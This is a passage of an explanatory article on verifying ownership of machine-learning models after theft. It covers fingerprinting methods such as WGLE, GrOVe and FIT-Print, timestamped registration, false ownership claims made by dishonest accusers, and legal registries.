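WGLE avoids the problem by writing a 200-bit string into the network. Each bit corresponds to one edge and is 1 if the two linked nodes' predictions are more alike than their features, and 0 otherwise. WGLE flagged no independent models in any of these tests. The stronger argument for it is that the owner can calculate the chance of an accidental match, as with the bit strings in image generators. But the owner has to alter the model before releasing it, and on CS WGLE missed almost every heavily pruned copy.

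### The procedure for a dispute

An accuser also has to show which model came first, which a match alone usually can't do. Waheed and colleagues therefore assume a formal procedure with a trusted third party as the verifier.

Each owner registers a model before deploying it by computing a cryptographic commitment to it, such as a hash, and getting a secure timestamp for that commitment. The timestamp can come from a public timestamping service, a blockchain or the verifier's signature. A hash is a short string that changes if even one weight changes, and publishing it doesn't reveal the weights.

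To start a dispute, the accuser submits the commitment and timestamp and names a suspect, who must submit the same. The verifier then takes five steps:

1. Check that each model agrees with its commitment and timestamp.
2. Reject the claim unless the accuser's timestamp is earlier.
3. Inspect both models for unusual layers that could disguise the outputs.
4. Draw a verification graph from the same kind of data as the target's training data.
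5. Run both models on that graph and apply GrOVe's classifier.

An accused thief could submit an innocent model and keep running the stolen one. The verifier therefore also sends queries to the suspect's live service and checks that its answers are identical to those of the submitted model. Cryptographic methods or secure hardware could let the verifier run the checks without seeing an owner's weights, but Waheed and colleagues leave that design to others.

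The timestamp shows when somebody registered a model, which may be long after its training. Suppose company A trains a network in March but doesn't register it until June. If company B extracts a surrogate in April and registers it in May, B has the earlier timestamp and could accuse A of copying. The procedure protects A only if A registers before giving anybody access to the network. A also has to register each fine-tuned version, because each one has a different hash.

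### Dishonest owners

Most research on model ownership assumes that the accuser is honest and the suspect may be lying. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a dishonest accuser and an innocent suspect. In the 16 watermarks and fingerprints it surveys, the accuser supplies the evidence, which is a set of test inputs and the answers a stolen copy should give. A dishonest owner can choose inputs on which unrelated models for the same task also give those answers. If the owner registers them before a competitor releases a model, the competitor's model matches and the timestamps support the false claim.

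Liu and colleagues tried this against six methods, including the conferrable examples of Lukas and colleagues. One of the suspects was a real commercial service, Amazon's Rekognition, which detects features of faces. They considered three ways for a judge to set the threshold. The most lenient to the accuser is the highest match rate among some independent models, and the strictest is the lowest match rate among some extracted copies. The third is the average over both groups, which they consider the most sensible. These are the results for the method of Lukas and colleagues:

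| Task | Lenient threshold | Average threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's match rate under a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 14% | 30% | 46% | 72.6% |
| Faces (Rekognition) | 21% | 28.5% | 36% | 68.4% |

In all three tasks, the innocent model matched the dishonest evidence better than the least similar extracted copy matched honest evidence, so a better threshold wouldn't help. The false claims passed the average threshold for all six methods on all three tasks, and the strict one in most cases. The accuser's model and the innocent one had different architectures and training data, which should have made a match less likely. A low false positive rate measured with honest evidence therefore doesn't protect against an accuser who cheats.

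The attack requires data similar to the competitor's training data, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer. Liu and colleagues left that case for later work and tested only image classifiers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and run the accuser's inputs on them. If those models match too, the judge rejects the claim. This works only if accusers have to register their evidence before the competitor's model exists. Otherwise a dishonest owner can tailor the evidence to that model, and the judge's models won't match it. When they wrote, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamp.

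The competitor can also defend the model in advance with adversarial training, though this puts the burden on the innocent party. On CIFAR-10, it cut the innocent model's match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but also lowered its accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

A simpler protection is for the verifier to choose the test inputs, and only after a dispute starts. GrOVe does this, and Waheed and colleagues argue that it makes such false claims impossible. The argument is good, but their experiments cover only dishonest suspects. N. Asokan worked on both GrOVe and the false-claims study.

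In several methods for image generators, the owner chooses the prompts, the starting noise or the bit reader. A verifier could extend Liu and colleagues' suggestion to these methods by running the owner's prompts or noise on several unrelated public models, and the bit reader on pictures from unrelated sources. If the claim also succeeds in these tests, the match is not evidence of ownership.

### A target fixed in advance

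Another answer is to make the evidence harder to fake. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes false claims to the freedom that most fingerprints allow. If a match means only that two models answer alike, a dishonest owner can use very easy inputs, on which all good models answer alike. Such inputs reduced an unrelated model's distance from the target under ModelDiff, an existing fingerprint, from 0.131 to 0.093. Genuine derivatives averaged 0.108, so the unrelated model looked more like a copy than the average derivative did.

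FIT-Print therefore requires the model's outputs to encode a pattern that the owner registered in advance, such as a logo of 16 by 16 black and white squares. In one version, FIT-ModelDiff, each square depends on a photograph and a slightly altered copy of it. The verifier runs the model on both and computes the cosine similarity of the two outputs, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. The square is one colour if the similarity is above 0.92 and the other if it is below.

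Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the photograph the probabilities (0.9, 0.1). If it gives the altered copy (0.8, 0.2), the similarity is 0.99 and the square is white. If it gives (0.3, 0.7), the similarity is 0.49 and the square is black. The owner adjusts the alterations until the target model's squares form the whole logo, and includes some fine-tuned and pruned copies of the model in this process so that the logo carries over to them. The owner then registers the model, the altered photographs and the logo with a timestamp.

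The verifier calls a suspect stolen if at most 31.6% of its squares are wrong, which is 80 out of 256. If an unrelated model colours each square at random, the chance of a false alarm is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{80}\binom{256}{d}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{256} \le 10^{-9}.$$

Shao and colleagues tested 48 models derived from four image classifiers, along with 144 comparisons between unrelated models. A second version of FIT-Print, FIT-LIME, sets each square by how much a region of the picture matters to the model's prediction. All of the methods caught the direct copies and the fine-tuned ones, so the table shows only the harder cases:

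| Method | Extracted surrogates caught | Models moved to a new task caught | Unrelated models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 50% | Not applicable | 30.6% |
| MetaV | 87.5% | Not applicable | 4.8% |
| ModelDiff | 50% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Zest | 25% | Not applicable | 7.6% |
| SAC | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |
| FIT-Print, both versions | 100% | 100% | 0% |

They also tried to cheat FIT-Print by adjusting the photographs so that unrelated models would produce the logo too. Those models' error rates hardly changed and stayed above the threshold.

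However, the unrelated models were easy to distinguish from the target. They descended from the other three classifiers, each of which differed from the target in architecture, training data or both. The experiment included no independent model with the same architecture and training data as the target.

The one-in-a-billion figure also depends on unrelated models giving random squares, which they don't always do. When the verifier could see only labels, unrelated models got an average of 36.9% of the squares wrong with FIT-ModelDiff. That is about four standard deviations below the 50% expected from random squares, and close to the 31.6% threshold. FIT-Print still flagged none of these models, but the one-in-a-billion figure doesn't apply in this setting.

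The choice of logo matters because a model that gives the same colour every time will match most of a logo that is mostly blank. A registry could prevent this by assigning each owner a random pattern, and random patterns worked as well as logos in the experiments.

Shao and colleagues have not formally proved that FIT-Print resists false claims, and they don't know whether it can work for diffusion models, whose outputs involve randomness. TrajPrint gives some indication of whether it can, since it also fixes its pattern in advance. Fingerprints from the TrajPrint variant that searched from random noise still falsely matched unrelated models.

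### Registries and the law

FIT-Print and GrOVe both need a trusted institution to act as registry and verifier. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that no such institution has been set up and that there are no mature legal provisions for one, and they suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could fill the role. The technical papers describe a judge who accepts a claim when a score passes a threshold, but they don't establish whether a court would accept the score as evidence or what error rate it would tolerate.

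Waheed and colleagues expect owners to register voluntarily because registration protects them against theft. They add that regulators may later require it and that insurers might demand it before covering losses from model theft.

An owner can already get a timestamp from a public timestamping service or a blockchain, without waiting for a registry. If the method uses test inputs and expected answers, the owner should timestamp them along with the model. If a competitor has no timestamp, the two sides would have to argue about release dates and training records instead.
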